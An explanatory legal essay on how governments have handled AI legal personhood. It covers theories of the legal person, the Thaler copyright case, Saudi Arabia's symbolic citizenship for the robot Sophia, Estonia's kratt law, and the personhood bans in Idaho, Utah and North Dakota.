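# How governments have acted on AI legal personhood, from the robot Sophia to the American bans

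## What legal personhood is and how a government can grant or refuse it

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or owe duties in one's own name under a legal system. A legal person can, for instance, own a house, sue a neighbour or run up a debt. Lawyers call human beings natural persons, and usually call nonhuman legal persons, such as companies, cities and states, juridical persons. Since 2017 a few governments have considered whether an AI system could also be a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for the robot Sophia, Estonia considered a legal status for software agents, Idaho and Utah barred personhood for AI along with animals and nature, and legislators in Ohio and Tennessee drafted measures against AI personhood alone.

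An entity does not have to be conscious to be a legal person. A company has no body or feelings, but it can sign contracts and own buildings. It also owes its own debts, so a creditor ordinarily cannot collect them from the shareholders. A newborn child has feelings but cannot sign anything, and is still a legal person, with a parent or guardian to act for it. In maritime law, the victim of a collision can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), by the law professor Matthew Liebman, counts ships, companies and municipalities among the nonhuman persons that American law already has. The law has also denied full personhood to conscious human beings. *Legal Personhood* (2023), by the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, gives the examples of slaves and of married women, whose legal status the common-law doctrine of coverture largely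 merged into that of their husbands.

### Two theories of the legal person

On the older account, having a legal right or duty is enough to make something a legal person. The American scholar John Chipman Gray defined a person in 1909 as "a subject of legal rights and duties", though he supposed that something with duties and no rights would still be a person. The jurist John Salmond, writing at about the same time, called a person any being, human or not, that the law regards as capable of rights or duties. Kurki named this the orthodox view, and it remains the dominant one. On this view, calling something a person tells a lawyer very little about it. If a legislature gave an elephant or a computer a single legal right, it would be a person, but it would not gain any other rights or duties as a result.

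Some judges have also required that a legal person be able to bear duties as well as hold rights. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person because it found that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties. As Liebman notes, courts that argue this way contradict themselves, because they still treat infants, who cannot bear duties either, as persons.

Reading "or" for "and" does not completely fix the orthodox theory, because it still needs an account of what a right is, and both main accounts give awkward results. Under the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a creditor can insist on payment or waive it. Infants have no such control, so they would have no rights, yet every Western legal system counts them as persons. Under the interest theory, one has a right whenever another's duty serves one's interests. Laws against cruelty serve animals'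 interests, so animals would have rights and therefore be persons, yet courts in the United States have consistently held that they are not.

Kurki's bundle theory treats legal personhood, like ownership, as a cluster of separate rights, powers and duties, which he calls the incidents of personhood. No single incident is necessary or sufficient, so he does not look for a single test. Active incidents require some ability to understand and act. Passive incidents do not, so even a baby can have them. Suing can involve both kinds, since a guardian can bring a case in a child's name (passive), but only someone with legal competence can decide to bring one (active).

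| Incident | Infant | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Active: making contracts alone | No; a representative acts | No |
| Active: deciding to sue | No; a representative decides | No |
| Active: liability for crimes and injuries | Generally no | No |
| Passive: strong protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | No; welfare laws forbid some maltreatment |
| Passive: being party to a contract that someone else makes | Yes | No |
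| Passive: owning property | Yes | Ordinarily no; pet trusts in some American states come close |
| Passive: freedom from being owned | Yes | No |
| Passive: having a lawsuit in one's own name | Yes | Usually no |
| Passive: status as a crime victim, or as an injured party with a claim to compensation | Yes | Usually no |

The infant has all the passive parts of the bundle and the animal has only a few, which is why lawyers can call one a person and the other a thing although neither can sign a lease. The theory also accounts for cases that don't fit a yes-or-no test. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), which Liebman recounts, Chief Justice Roger Taney held in the same opinion that an enslaved woman was property and that she was a "person" whom the government could punish for stealing mail, which left her with the burdens of personhood and almost none of its protections.

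The bundle theory draws no clear line between persons and non-persons, as Kurki concedes. His critic Raffael Fasel would keep the simpler formula and only tighten it, so that a person is whoever holds fundamental rights. But the bundle theory is more useful for understanding what governments do, because a legislature can grant one incident and withhold the others. Prall (2025) applies the theory this way to animals, arguing that American law should begin by giving sentient animals (those able to have experiences that feel good or bad) rights to bodily integrity and liberty, and probably life.

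### Citizenship is something else

Citizenship is a tie between a person and a particular state. It typically brings a passport, a right to live in the country and, for adults, a vote. A foreign tourist lacks this tie to the country she is visiting but is still a legal person there. She can buy a car, sue over a broken leg and go to prison. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights promises recognition as a person before the law "everywhere", not only in one's own country. Amy's case is an uglier example of legal personhood without citizenship. Two years before Taney ruled that she was a person who could be punished, he had written the *Dred Scott* decision, under which Black Americans could not be citizens.

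Nationality law ordinarily presupposes someone who is already a person, but Kurki thinks it is not obvious that granting a machine citizenship would also make it a legal person, and that the answer depends on the jurisdiction. A government that calls a robot a citizen has therefore not yet settled whether the robot can own property.

### Where AI stands without a special statute

Where no legislature has acted, an AI system is property or a tool, and the law treats its acts as those of people or companies. If a retailer's software orders a thousand umbrellas, the retailer has bought them. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian can seek compensation from the company that made it or runs it. According to Liebman, the present rule places liability on the system's creator, though some scholars want to make AI directly liable because its decisions can be opaque and contrary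 to what its makers intended.

Kurki offers three scales for measuring how far a legal system has moved from this starting point: whether the AI has rights and duties separate from its owner's, whether it can make legally binding decisions that the owner cannot cancel, and whether the AI or someone else is held responsible for harm. By default, an AI system is at the bottom of all three. A legal system can also move further on one scale than on another. For example, a law could let an AI agent make contracts that its owner may later cancel, and still hold the owner responsible for every injury.

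The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the default in copyright. In 2019 he applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and a district court and then the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal. The D.C. Circuit's decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), rests on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what its provisions assume about authors. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. It ordinarily lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Widows, widowers and children can inherit an author's interest, transfers need a signature, some provisions refer to nationality and domicile, and joint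 authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act treats machines only as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

This is close to a list of incidents, and the judges treated it somewhat as a bundle theorist would, denying that any one item was necessary. They observed that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when coverture kept them from owning their copyrights. But from the list as a whole they concluded that an author must be human, which is a stricter condition than being a legal person. Thaler had pointed out that companies can be authors of work they commission. The D.C. Circuit replied that under the Act a company is only "considered" the author, and that a human being must have made the work first. By that reasoning, a machine would not become an author even if a legislature made it a legal person.

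Under the ruling, someone who makes a work with the help of AI can still be its author. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. Nor did they consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he built and used the machine, since he had not raised it in time. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, which left the decision standing (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

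### What a government can do

Scholars disagree about whether a legislature can make anything at all a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that it can, AI included, because personhood requires only a decision by some legal authority. Kurki replies with the example of a sip of coffee he once took. Parliament could pass an act making the sip a person, he argues, but it is hard to understand what the act would mean, since nothing can be good or bad for a sip. He would limit personhood mainly to sentient beings and organised groups, with AI as a possible addition. Both sides accept that the act would be valid law but differ over how to describe its effect, which is a good reason to look past the word "person" in any measure and ask which incidents of personhood it grants or removes.

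A government has four main options. It can announce that an AI has a legal status, create a limited status, define "person" to exclude AI, or forbid recognition. An announcement takes the least effort, because an official can simply declare at a conference that a robot is a citizen. Unless a decree or statute follows, though, judges have no law to apply.

Granting a limited status requires legislation. The European Parliament made the best-known proposal in *Civil law rules on robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" "in the long run", with an obligation to make good any damage they caused. It also proposed a compensation fund for damage that insurance did not cover. The resolution did not create the status, and the law firm Dentons explained to its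 clients that the Commission could refuse the request if it gave reasons.

The proposal mentions only a duty to pay damages, but a robot with that duty would need money. As Kurki points out, it would therefore also have to be able to own property and take part in transactions. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. They thought its supporters overrated what robots could do, and they argued that no existing model of personhood fitted. If robots were persons in the way that humans are, they would acquire human rights, while the model used for companies would require human beings behind the robots to direct them.

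The point about companies is weaker than it looks, at least in America, where the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that flexible company law would let someone give an AI system complete and irrevocable control of a corporation. Liebman records a more worrying objection, that personhood for AI could shield its makers from liability, much as a company shields its shareholders. Insurance or a no-fault compensation scheme would pay the victim without that risk and without creating a new kind of legal person.

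A statute can use the language of rights without creating even a limited legal status. Virginia's code gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gunkel takes this as a real grant of rights. Kurki reads it as shorthand that avoids repeating the traffic rules, and he notes that the same code speaks of the rights of bicycles. If a driver crushed a robot, the compensation would presumably go to its owner. Kurki's reading seems more convincing, since the robot gains almost nothing else on the list of incidents.

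A state can exclude AI from legal personhood by defining "person" or by banning the grant of personhood. In 2023 North Dakota's legislators considered a bill that would have forbidden personhood for AI, animals, environmental elements and even corporations. They amended it into a general definition of "person" for use in reading the state's statutes, and the governor signed that version. Liebman treats it separately from the Idaho and Utah laws because a definition governs what a word means in the code, while a ban forbids granting the status itself. Both are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal.

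All of these American measures come from states, because state law largely governs the matters for which personhood is most important. States decide who can form a company, hold land, sue over an injury or marry, so a state legislature that excludes AI from its definition of "person" settles many practical questions at once. State legislators are also used to arguing over who counts as a person. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, they have proposed 36 bills to make foetuses legal persons, by a count that Liebman cites, and at least six have passed. Congress controls federal subjects such as copyright, so a state could not make the Creativity Machine an author by declaring it a person. Thaler's defeat in federal court also does not decide whether a machine could own land in Idaho.

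## Saudi Arabia's citizenship for the robot Sophia and Estonia's kratt law

On 25 October 2017, the American business journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed a humanoid robot named Sophia on stage in Riyadh. The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics had built Sophia in 2015. During the interview, Sorkin told the robot that he had just heard some news: "you have been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". Sophia thanked the kingdom and called the distinction historic. The interview took place at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund hosted to promote Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil.

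The Ministry of Culture and Information confirmed the announcement in a statement but did not reply when DW asked what benefits the robot would receive, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017). Saud al-Qahtani, an adviser to the royal court, wrote on Twitter that the citizenship was "a symbolic gesture" to celebrate Neom, a $500 billion business zone that the kingdom had unveiled the day before, according to Middle East Eye's *Did Saudi Arabia just give this robot more rights than its women?*

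Sophia could hold a stilted conversation and make 62 expressions with its silicone face. Its inventor, David Hanson, had told a television host that it was "basically alive". The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017) called it a cleverly built puppet whose one-liners seemed to be prewritten responses to key words. The following month, Ben Goertzel, chief scientist at Hanson's company, acknowledged that it might not be true AI, though he thought it a work of art (The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017)).

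### Did Sophia become a citizen in law?

No decree or passport has come to light. Middle East Eye wrote that the robot had received a passport, and The New Arab's *Sophia the 'Saudi' robot calls for women's rights* (2017) added that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had presented it at the summit, but neither showed the document. The passport story may have started with a tweet by al-Qahtani, which mentioned a passport as well as nationality, according to the fuller account on the Lebanese site WEE Portal. *Report on Citizenship Law* (Alsabeehg, 2022), a survey of Saudi nationality law, described the grant of citizenship and cited only a BBC article for it.

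A foreigner seeking Saudi citizenship ordinarily has to apply and meet the conditions in Article 9 of the 1954 nationality law, nearly all of which Sophia would have failed to meet.

| Condition for naturalisation | Sophia in October 2017 |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 by the Islamic calendar | About two years old |
| Ten years' continuous legal residence | Visiting for a conference |
| Good mental and physical health, with a public hospital's report | Nothing for a doctor to examine |
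| Good behaviour, with statements from an imam and an employer | Neither |
| An outstanding scientist, doctor or engineer, or a rare profession | Gave interviews |
| A lawful income | No income of its own |
| Fluent spoken and written Arabic | Spoke English on stage |
| Willing to give up an existing nationality | Had none |

Officials also score each applicant out of 33 for residence, qualifications and Saudi relatives. They reject anyone with fewer than 23 points, and Sophia would have scored zero. Atabekov and Yastrebov (2018), in *Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence Across Countries*, note that the robot never applied and conclude that the authorities should have refused it citizenship.

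Their argument leaves out Article 29, which lets the King grant citizenship to anyone, even people who do not meet the Article 9 conditions. In November 2021 King Salman used this discretion to naturalise a group of doctors, clerics and academics, apparently without applications, and the state news agency reported his approval. So Sophia's failure to meet the ordinary conditions would not have made a royal grant invalid. But there is no published royal order for Sophia, and it is doubtful that "anyone" includes a machine. Citizenship normally presupposes a person, and a power to waive the age limit for a person does not obviously include the power to make a thing a person.

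There is no sign that Sophia gained any of the rights or duties that come with legal personhood either. Nobody appointed a guardian to sue on its behalf, and nobody explained how it could own property or who would pay if it hurt someone. Freedom from being owned would have been the most dramatic change, because Hanson Robotics would have lost its most famous machine. But the company remained the owner, and two years later it was still exhibiting Sophia, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon.

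Fernandes (2020) interviewed Hanson for *Robot citizenship and women's rights*, a master's thesis on the case. He told her that he had not known about the citizenship beforehand and "saw about it on the news the next day". That is a little hard to reconcile with the robot's fluent speech of thanks, unless a colleague or the organisers had prepared it. Hanson also said that the company had considered rejecting the honour because of Saudi Arabia's human rights record, but decided to have Sophia speak up for women's rights instead. Goertzel told Fernandes that the Saudi decision was "not very deeply thought out". When she asked whether the citizenship was more than a title, he replied that Saudi citizenship means whatever the country's leaders decide at the time.

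### How commentators read the announcement

Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics then at the University of Bath, called Sophia's citizenship "obviously bullshit" in an interview with The Verge. She objected to the idea of "a supposed equal you can turn on and off", and asked how it would affect people to think they could buy a citizen. Her more practical worry was that firms could pass their legal and tax liabilities to AI systems if those systems became legal persons, as companies are. In *Much Ado about Robots* (Cato Unbound, 2018), the law professor Ryan Calo was content to "note the ugly irony and move on".

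Saudi Arabia gave a robot citizenship while denying citizenship or full rights to many people. The BBC reported that the robot "seemed to have secured more rights than women in the country", since it had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman with a four-year-old child by a Lebanese man, said that it "hit a sore spot that a robot has citizenship and my daughter doesn't" (The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017)). The journalist Murtaza Hussain, quoted in The New Arab's *Robot Sophia has more rights than Saudi Arabia's migrant workers*, observed that the robot had become a citizen before migrants who had lived in the country all their lives and worked under kafala, the sponsorship system that ties foreign workers to an employer.

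Taken literally, the comparison with women is wrong. Sophia could go bareheaded because nobody applied the dress code to it, just as nobody applies it to a shop mannequin. But Shaikh's complaint does not depend on Sophia having any rights, because even a purely symbolic announcement gave a machine an honour that the law withheld from her daughter. Children of a Saudi father are citizens from birth, wherever they are born. A child born in the kingdom to a Saudi mother and a foreign father must usually wait until 18, then apply within a year and show permanent residence, good conduct and fluent Arabic.

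*The Political Choreography of the Sophia Robot*, by the philosophers Parviainen and Coeckelbergh, treats the robot's public appearances as a political performance rather than focusing on its legal status. In their view, according to Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance*, Sophia's world tour helped to build a market for social robots. The timing fits, since Sophia had appeared at the United Nations in New York only two weeks before Riyadh. The Saudi government also had something of its own to promote, and if Hanson's account is right, it did not consult him about the citizenship.

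A few writers took the grant more seriously as a precedent. Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018), by Roland Benedikter, called it a historic moment for humanity. Atabekov and Yastrebov compared the grant with a Japanese case from the same year, in which a chatbot called Shibuya Mirai received a residence permit in Tokyo. The chatbot, which passed messages between local residents and officials, did not meet the normal conditions for a permit either. Goertzel said in 2019 that he and Hanson had also discussed robot citizenship with the government of Malta. One idea was to start with a company that ran itself and owned a robot, since companies are already legal persons.

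The evidence best supports reading Sophia's citizenship as publicity, because the Saudi government's adviser described it as a symbol for an investment project. A precedent needs a rule, or at least a reason, that a later official or judge could follow, and Saudi Arabia gave neither. The case did show other governments how much attention they could attract by announcing a status for a machine.

### Estonia and the kratt

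Two weeks earlier, on 10 October 2017, Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* had reported that Estonia's economy ministry was working on legislation about the status of AI in legal disputes. Estonians called it the kratt law. In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that a farmer makes from hay or old household tools and brings to life by a bargain with the Devil. It fetches and steals for its master, but turns on him if he leaves it idle. The name suits a debate about useful machines that can do harm. "Kratt" became the everyday Estonian word for an AI system.

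The debate began with vehicles. Delivery robots had appeared on the pavements of Tallinn that summer, and the Government Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, was studying how to allow fully self-driving cars. Under traffic law, the driver is usually the first person considered liable when someone gets hurt. If there is no driver, the victim has to decide whether to claim against the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer, and may struggle to prove what went wrong. Marten Kaevats, the Government Office's adviser on digital policy, compared AI algorithms to a "black box" when the office announced its plans for a law and a national strategy (Estonia's Government Office's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy*).

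Estonia's planned law was to cover smart refrigerators, toys and trading bots as well as cars. Officials could have written separate rules for each kind of machine or one general rule on liability for algorithms. They also discussed giving algorithms their own legal status, as companies have.

Siim Sikkut, the official in charge of the government's IT strategy, described another possibility to Bloomberg, in which the law would create a "robot-agent", somewhere between a separate legal person and a piece of property. In ordinary private law, an agent can act for another person, for example by signing a contract that binds that person. A robot-agent could have done the same for its owner without owning anything itself. On Kurki's three scales, that would be a small step. The step would be much larger if the robot could also hold money, make decisions that its owner could not cancel, or owe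 compensation in its own name, and the term "robot-agent" did not specify which of these powers it would have.

Sikkut saw advantages in raising AI to the same legal level as people and companies. Triniti, a law firm the ministry had hired to analyse the proposal, disagreed, saying that making a robot a person "goes against Europe's humanist history", according to ABA Journal's *Estonia considering new legal status for artificial intelligence*. That objection is not very strong by itself, because European countries have long treated companies as persons. The better question is how a robot's personhood would affect someone the robot had injured.

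The press often made the plan sound more settled than it was. The Independent ran the Bloomberg story under the headline *Estonia plans to give robots legal recognition* (Ummelas, 2017), although the article described the robot-agent as one proposal under consideration. Emerging Europe's headline, *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, went further, but the article quoted Kaevats as saying that the legislative process "has just begun". He said the first full draft had come out on 16 October and was open to public discussion. Estonia's parliament never passed the draft.

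### What Estonia decided in 2019

A year into the debate, separate legal status was still the most discussed idea, but opinion was moving towards a general rule on liability (Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt Momentum*). By then the government had instructed an expert group to prepare a bill on the question and a national AI strategy. The bill was meant to permit kratts in all areas of life. When it announced the group, Estonia's Government Office described kratts as fully autonomous information systems.

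The group reported in May 2019 and rejected separate personhood. It reasoned that kratts are tools that carry out tasks set by humans, and so express human intention, directly or indirectly. A kratt's acts therefore count as those of its user, whether a government agency, a company or a private individual. The experts found no need to change the foundations of Estonian law but recommended amending particular statutes. The government's AI strategy for 2019 to 2021, adopted that July, took the same position and concentrated on getting ministries and businesses to use more AI.

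The argument that AI is a tool is convincing for a machine that follows a route or sorts applications. It is less convincing when the owner could not have predicted what the system would do, which was the original worry. But the law does not need to create a new legal person to deal with unpredictable systems. It can hold someone liable for a danger she introduced even if she could not foresee the particular accident, as it often does with animals and dangerous machinery.

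Suppose a delivery robot in Tallinn breaks a pedestrian's leg, and her losses come to €40,000. If a robot-agent were only its owner's representative, she would still claim against the delivery company, so the new status would make little difference to her. If the robot-agent were liable in its own name, she would claim against the robot, which would need a fund or an insurance policy to pay her. With a fund of €25,000, she would be €15,000 short unless the law also let her pursue the company. The company would have an incentive to keep the fund small, which is the danger Bryson saw in legal persons made of software.

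Under the 2019 position, the pedestrian claims against the company that was using the robot to make deliveries. The company cannot argue that the robot made the decision, because the robot's act counts as the company's. If a faulty sensor caused the accident, the company can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the pedestrian may be able to claim from the manufacturer directly. She does not win automatically, because treating the turn as the company's act does not settle whether the company was careless or must pay regardless of fault. She could have trouble proving carelessness if nobody can explain why the robot turned. Under a no-fault compensation scheme, she would not have to prove it.

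Estonia was still considering a general AI law in 2020, when the Ministry of Justice circulated an outline for legislation on algorithmic systems. The outline mainly aimed to protect people from the effects of such systems, for instance by letting them know when they were dealing with one, and it did not revive the robot-agent. After the European Commission announced plans for an AI regulation in 2021, the government dropped the national law and turned to negotiating the European one, according to *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*.

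The resulting EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI systems, not on the systems themselves. The Act doesn't set out who must compensate a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot, which is still largely governed by national law and EU rules on defective products. A revised directive on defective products expressly counts software as a product, so a fault in the robot's code could make its manufacturer liable, just as a faulty wheel could. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

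## Idaho and Utah: bans covering AI, animals and nature

American state legislators took up AI personhood while dealing with legal rights for rivers and farm animals, whereas in Estonia the question arose from delivery robots. Supporters of the rights of nature, a movement to give rivers, lakes and ecosystems legal rights or personhood, had been winning local ordinances since 2006. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights so that residents could sue polluters on its behalf, though a federal court later struck the measure down, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’*. Florida responded to a similar campaign in 2020 by forbidding its local governments to grant rights to any part of the natural environment. Idaho went further in 2022, barring personhood for nature, animals and AI across the whole state.

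### Idaho's law of 2022

Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced House Bill 647 in February 2022. The first version barred personhood for "animals", which includes human beings, and for "inanimate objects", which might include companies. A committee approved it, but on 25 February the House sent it back to the committee, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 647* (2022). On 1 March Nichols introduced a replacement, House Bill 720, which added "nonhuman" before "animals" and a clause to preserve personhood for companies. The House passed it 50–17 and the Senate passed it 30–5. The governor signed it on 31 March, and it took effect on 1 July, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022).

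*Idaho Legislation*, by Blomquist and Long, reprints Idaho's law, which is two sentences long. Under the first, environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", regardless of other Idaho laws. Under the second, nothing in the section "revokes the status of legal person" of any municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The legislature placed the ban in the chapter of its code on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit.

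Nichols told colleagues that groups were using personhood to stop people from using natural resources. She also said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared a push to give farm animals rights. That worry was coherent, since livestock farming depends on owning animals. She said less about AI, but told the committee in February, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." The bill declared an emergency, but when a colleague asked whether Idaho had any such problem, Nichols said it did not and called her bill "proactive".

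For examples she had to look elsewhere, and Liebman found that she had described all three of them wrongly:

- **A tree that inherited a house.** This was an oak in Athens, Georgia. According to local legend, its owner deeded the tree to itself in 1832, along with the land within eight feet of it, but not a house. No judge has ever ruled on the deed, which may never have existed. The tree blew down in 1942, and the present one grew from its acorn.
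- **An orangutan that brought its personhood to Florida.** An Argentine court did call Sandra, a zoo orangutan, a nonhuman person, but an appeals court vacated that part of the ruling. Sandra now lives in a Florida sanctuary. There was no agreement to carry her status across the border.
- **A Texas brothel whose robots were about to get workers' rights.** In 2018 a Canadian company planned to open a robot brothel in Houston, and the city council quickly banned it. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots. The company had no reason to want them, since it would have had to pay wages.

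The brothel was the only one of the three that involved machines. In the Senate debate, Senator James Patrick said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." Senator Lee Heider warned that without the bill, a man who kicked a cat across the street could be arrested as if he had kicked a human being. Idaho already had an animal cruelty law, and nobody had proposed treating the two offences alike.

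### Utah's law of 2024

Walt Brooks, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, got the idea for House Bill 249 from a constituent. He told a committee in January 2024 that he "honestly just laughed", but after searching online he decided that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. He mentioned dairy cows, a river in Brazil that had been made a legal person, and Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, had asked the New York courts to free Happy and lost, though two judges dissented.

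The House approved Brooks's bill 58–11 and the Senate 19–6, on party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. It took effect on 1 May 2024. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has eleven categories, a list that later bills in other states would borrow:

1. artificial intelligence
2. inanimate objects
3. bodies of water
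4. land
5. real property, meaning buildings and other permanent structures
6. atmospheric gases
7. astronomical objects
8. weather
9. plants
10. nonhuman animals
11. any other living thing that is not a human being

Utah's ban applies to courts, the legislature, local councils, and any other state or local body that makes rules or decides cases. None of them may grant or recognise legal personhood for anything on the list. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". So a Utah judge may not treat an AI system in law as a human being or as something like a company.

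AI comes first on the list, but no speaker discusses it in Liebman's account of the hearings and floor debates. The witnesses talked mostly about the Great Salt Lake, which is shrinking. Six residents opposed the bill in its first hearing, including Nan Seymour of Save Our Great Salt Lake, who wanted personhood for the lake to help restore it. In a Utah State University poll, 60.1% of respondents supported giving the lake its own rights to water. According to Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks said he did not have the lake in mind when he began. Debele, who writes for a group that campaigns for the rights of ecosystems, noted that the ban on personhood for nature responded to an existing movement, while the ban on personhood for AI was "purely speculative". AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* likewise describes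 Idaho's bill as covering AI "only incidentally".

### North Dakota's ban that became a definition

In 2023, between the Idaho and Utah bans, North Dakota's legislators considered a stricter bill. As first written, *House Bill No. 1361* barred AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects from personhood "or any right personhood entails". It applied the same ban to corporations and government bodies, except those the state had recognised before the act took effect. It also declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal to" everything on the list.

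In *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361* (2023), Jacob Thomsen of the North Dakota Family Alliance urged senators to pass the bill, arguing that personhood carries the twelve rights in the state's Declaration of Rights and that these belong to "a living biological person". A company would not qualify under that test. Legislators instead replaced the ban with a definition of "person" that covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, and excludes environmental elements, AI, "an animal" and inanimate objects. The House approved this version 85–5, according to Plural's *HB 1361* (2023). The drafters left out the word "nonhuman" before "animal", which Idaho had needed a second bill to add, but the mistake is harmless because the definition begins by including individuals.

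### Are companies still persons?

| | Idaho (2022) | North Dakota (2023) | Utah (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Forbids granting personhood | Defines "person" in the state's statutes | Forbids granting or recognising personhood |
| Whom it binds | Does not specify | Anyone applying the statutes | Courts, legislature, local councils and many agencies |
| Meaning of personhood | No definition | Defines "person" only | Rights and obligations of an individual or other person |
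| Companies | Saves those recognised before 1 July 2022 | Includes organisations | Leaves them off the list |

Idaho's saving clause plainly protects a company founded in the state in 2021, but its July 2022 cutoff makes it unclear whether a company founded in 2024 is protected too. The newer company is protected if Idaho only had to recognise companies as a kind of legal person before the cutoff, but not if it had to recognise that particular company. The word "revokes" suggests the second reading, because nobody can revoke a status that does not exist yet.

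A company formed after the ban probably does not need the exemption clause. It is not an animal, an AI system or part of the environment, and it is hard to call it an inanimate object when it has no physical existence. If the ban did cover such companies, Idaho would have stopped creating new corporate persons in 2022, which no legislator proposed. In *House Bill 720*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which supported the bill, Miller (2022) read the clause as exempting businesses in general. North Dakota's first draft would have posed a much greater risk to new companies, because it named corporations in its ban.

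Utah's law has no clause preserving the legal personhood of companies. When a reporter asked Brooks whether companies should lose their personhood, he would not say, replying that the bill's intent was "to define personhood as a human being". Senator Michael Kennedy told a committee, wrongly, that companies had rights but were not persons. The law's text is safer for companies than these remarks suggest, because its definition refers to persons "other than an individual" and another part of Utah's code counts corporations as persons.

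Linda Halsey's *Why Idaho Should Revisit Its Prohibition of Personhood for AI*, published in the Idaho Law Review in 2024, argues that Idaho's ban on AI personhood conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations", which are companies run entirely by software. Such a company might have no human managers, and an AI system might sign its leases, pay its contractors and decide when it sues. According to Liebman, Halsey wants the state to repeal the ban because of this conflict.

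As worded, neither law clearly applies to this company. The company holds the lease and owes the rent, and the software has no more right to the building than a human manager would have. A landlord in Utah could argue that a court would be recognising AI as a legal person if it enforced the lease, but the judge could answer that the tenant is the company.

Halsey's argument is stronger as a point about what the ban achieves. Software that controls a company can use the company's property, contracts and access to the courts, even though no government has granted the software any rights. To prevent that, a judge would have to examine who or what runs the company and decide how much of it software may run. Many companies already use AI for some of their management, and neither law includes a test for how much is too much.

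### Liebman's critique and the defenders' replies

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah laws fit neither the orthodox theory of legal personhood nor the bundle theory. Both states' cruelty laws already entitle some animals to food and water. On the orthodox theory, this makes those animals persons to a limited extent, which contradicts the bans. On the bundle theory, personhood is a matter of degree, but the bans treat it as something a government either grants or withholds.

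He then considers three ways a bundle theorist could read the bans. They might forbid every incident of personhood, but that would conflict with the cruelty laws and with a Utah statute that lets people leave money in trust for a pet. They might forbid only the complete set, which wouldn't help a judge, since even infants lack the complete set. Or they might forbid whatever number of incidents makes something a person, and then someone has to determine that number. It is unclear, for example, whether a court could give a sentient robot a right to a power supply but not to property, or whether a city could impose a tax on an AI system.

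The mismatch with theory is a minor problem by itself. A legislature can define a word however it likes, and the orthodox theory had trouble explaining the status of animals long before Idaho's ban. The vagueness is more serious, because a judge cannot apply Utah's ban to a robot's power supply without choosing one of the three readings.

Idaho's law is even looser in one respect, because it forbids only granting personhood. A judge who thought that the common law already made something a person could claim to be recognising that status rather than granting it. Utah's law forbids both granting and recognising personhood.

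Liebman also objects that the bans let companies remain legal persons, though their stated aim is to reserve personhood for human beings. He attributes this to the economic interests that corporate personhood serves. Michelle Stennett, an Idaho senator, had raised the same inconsistency in committee, and Nichols replied only that her bill would not interfere with companies. Nichols could have given a better answer by pointing out that some courts have limited personhood to human beings and the legal entities they create.

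By Liebman's count, Democrats voted 34–3 against the two bills and Republicans 162–5 in favour. The Republican figure is slightly too high, because the official tallies show only 157 votes in favour from both parties combined, but the party split is clear. Liebman connects it with a religious conservatism that resists extending personhood. But Grant Burgoyne, an Idaho Democrat, called personhood for animals "absurd" and voted for the ban.

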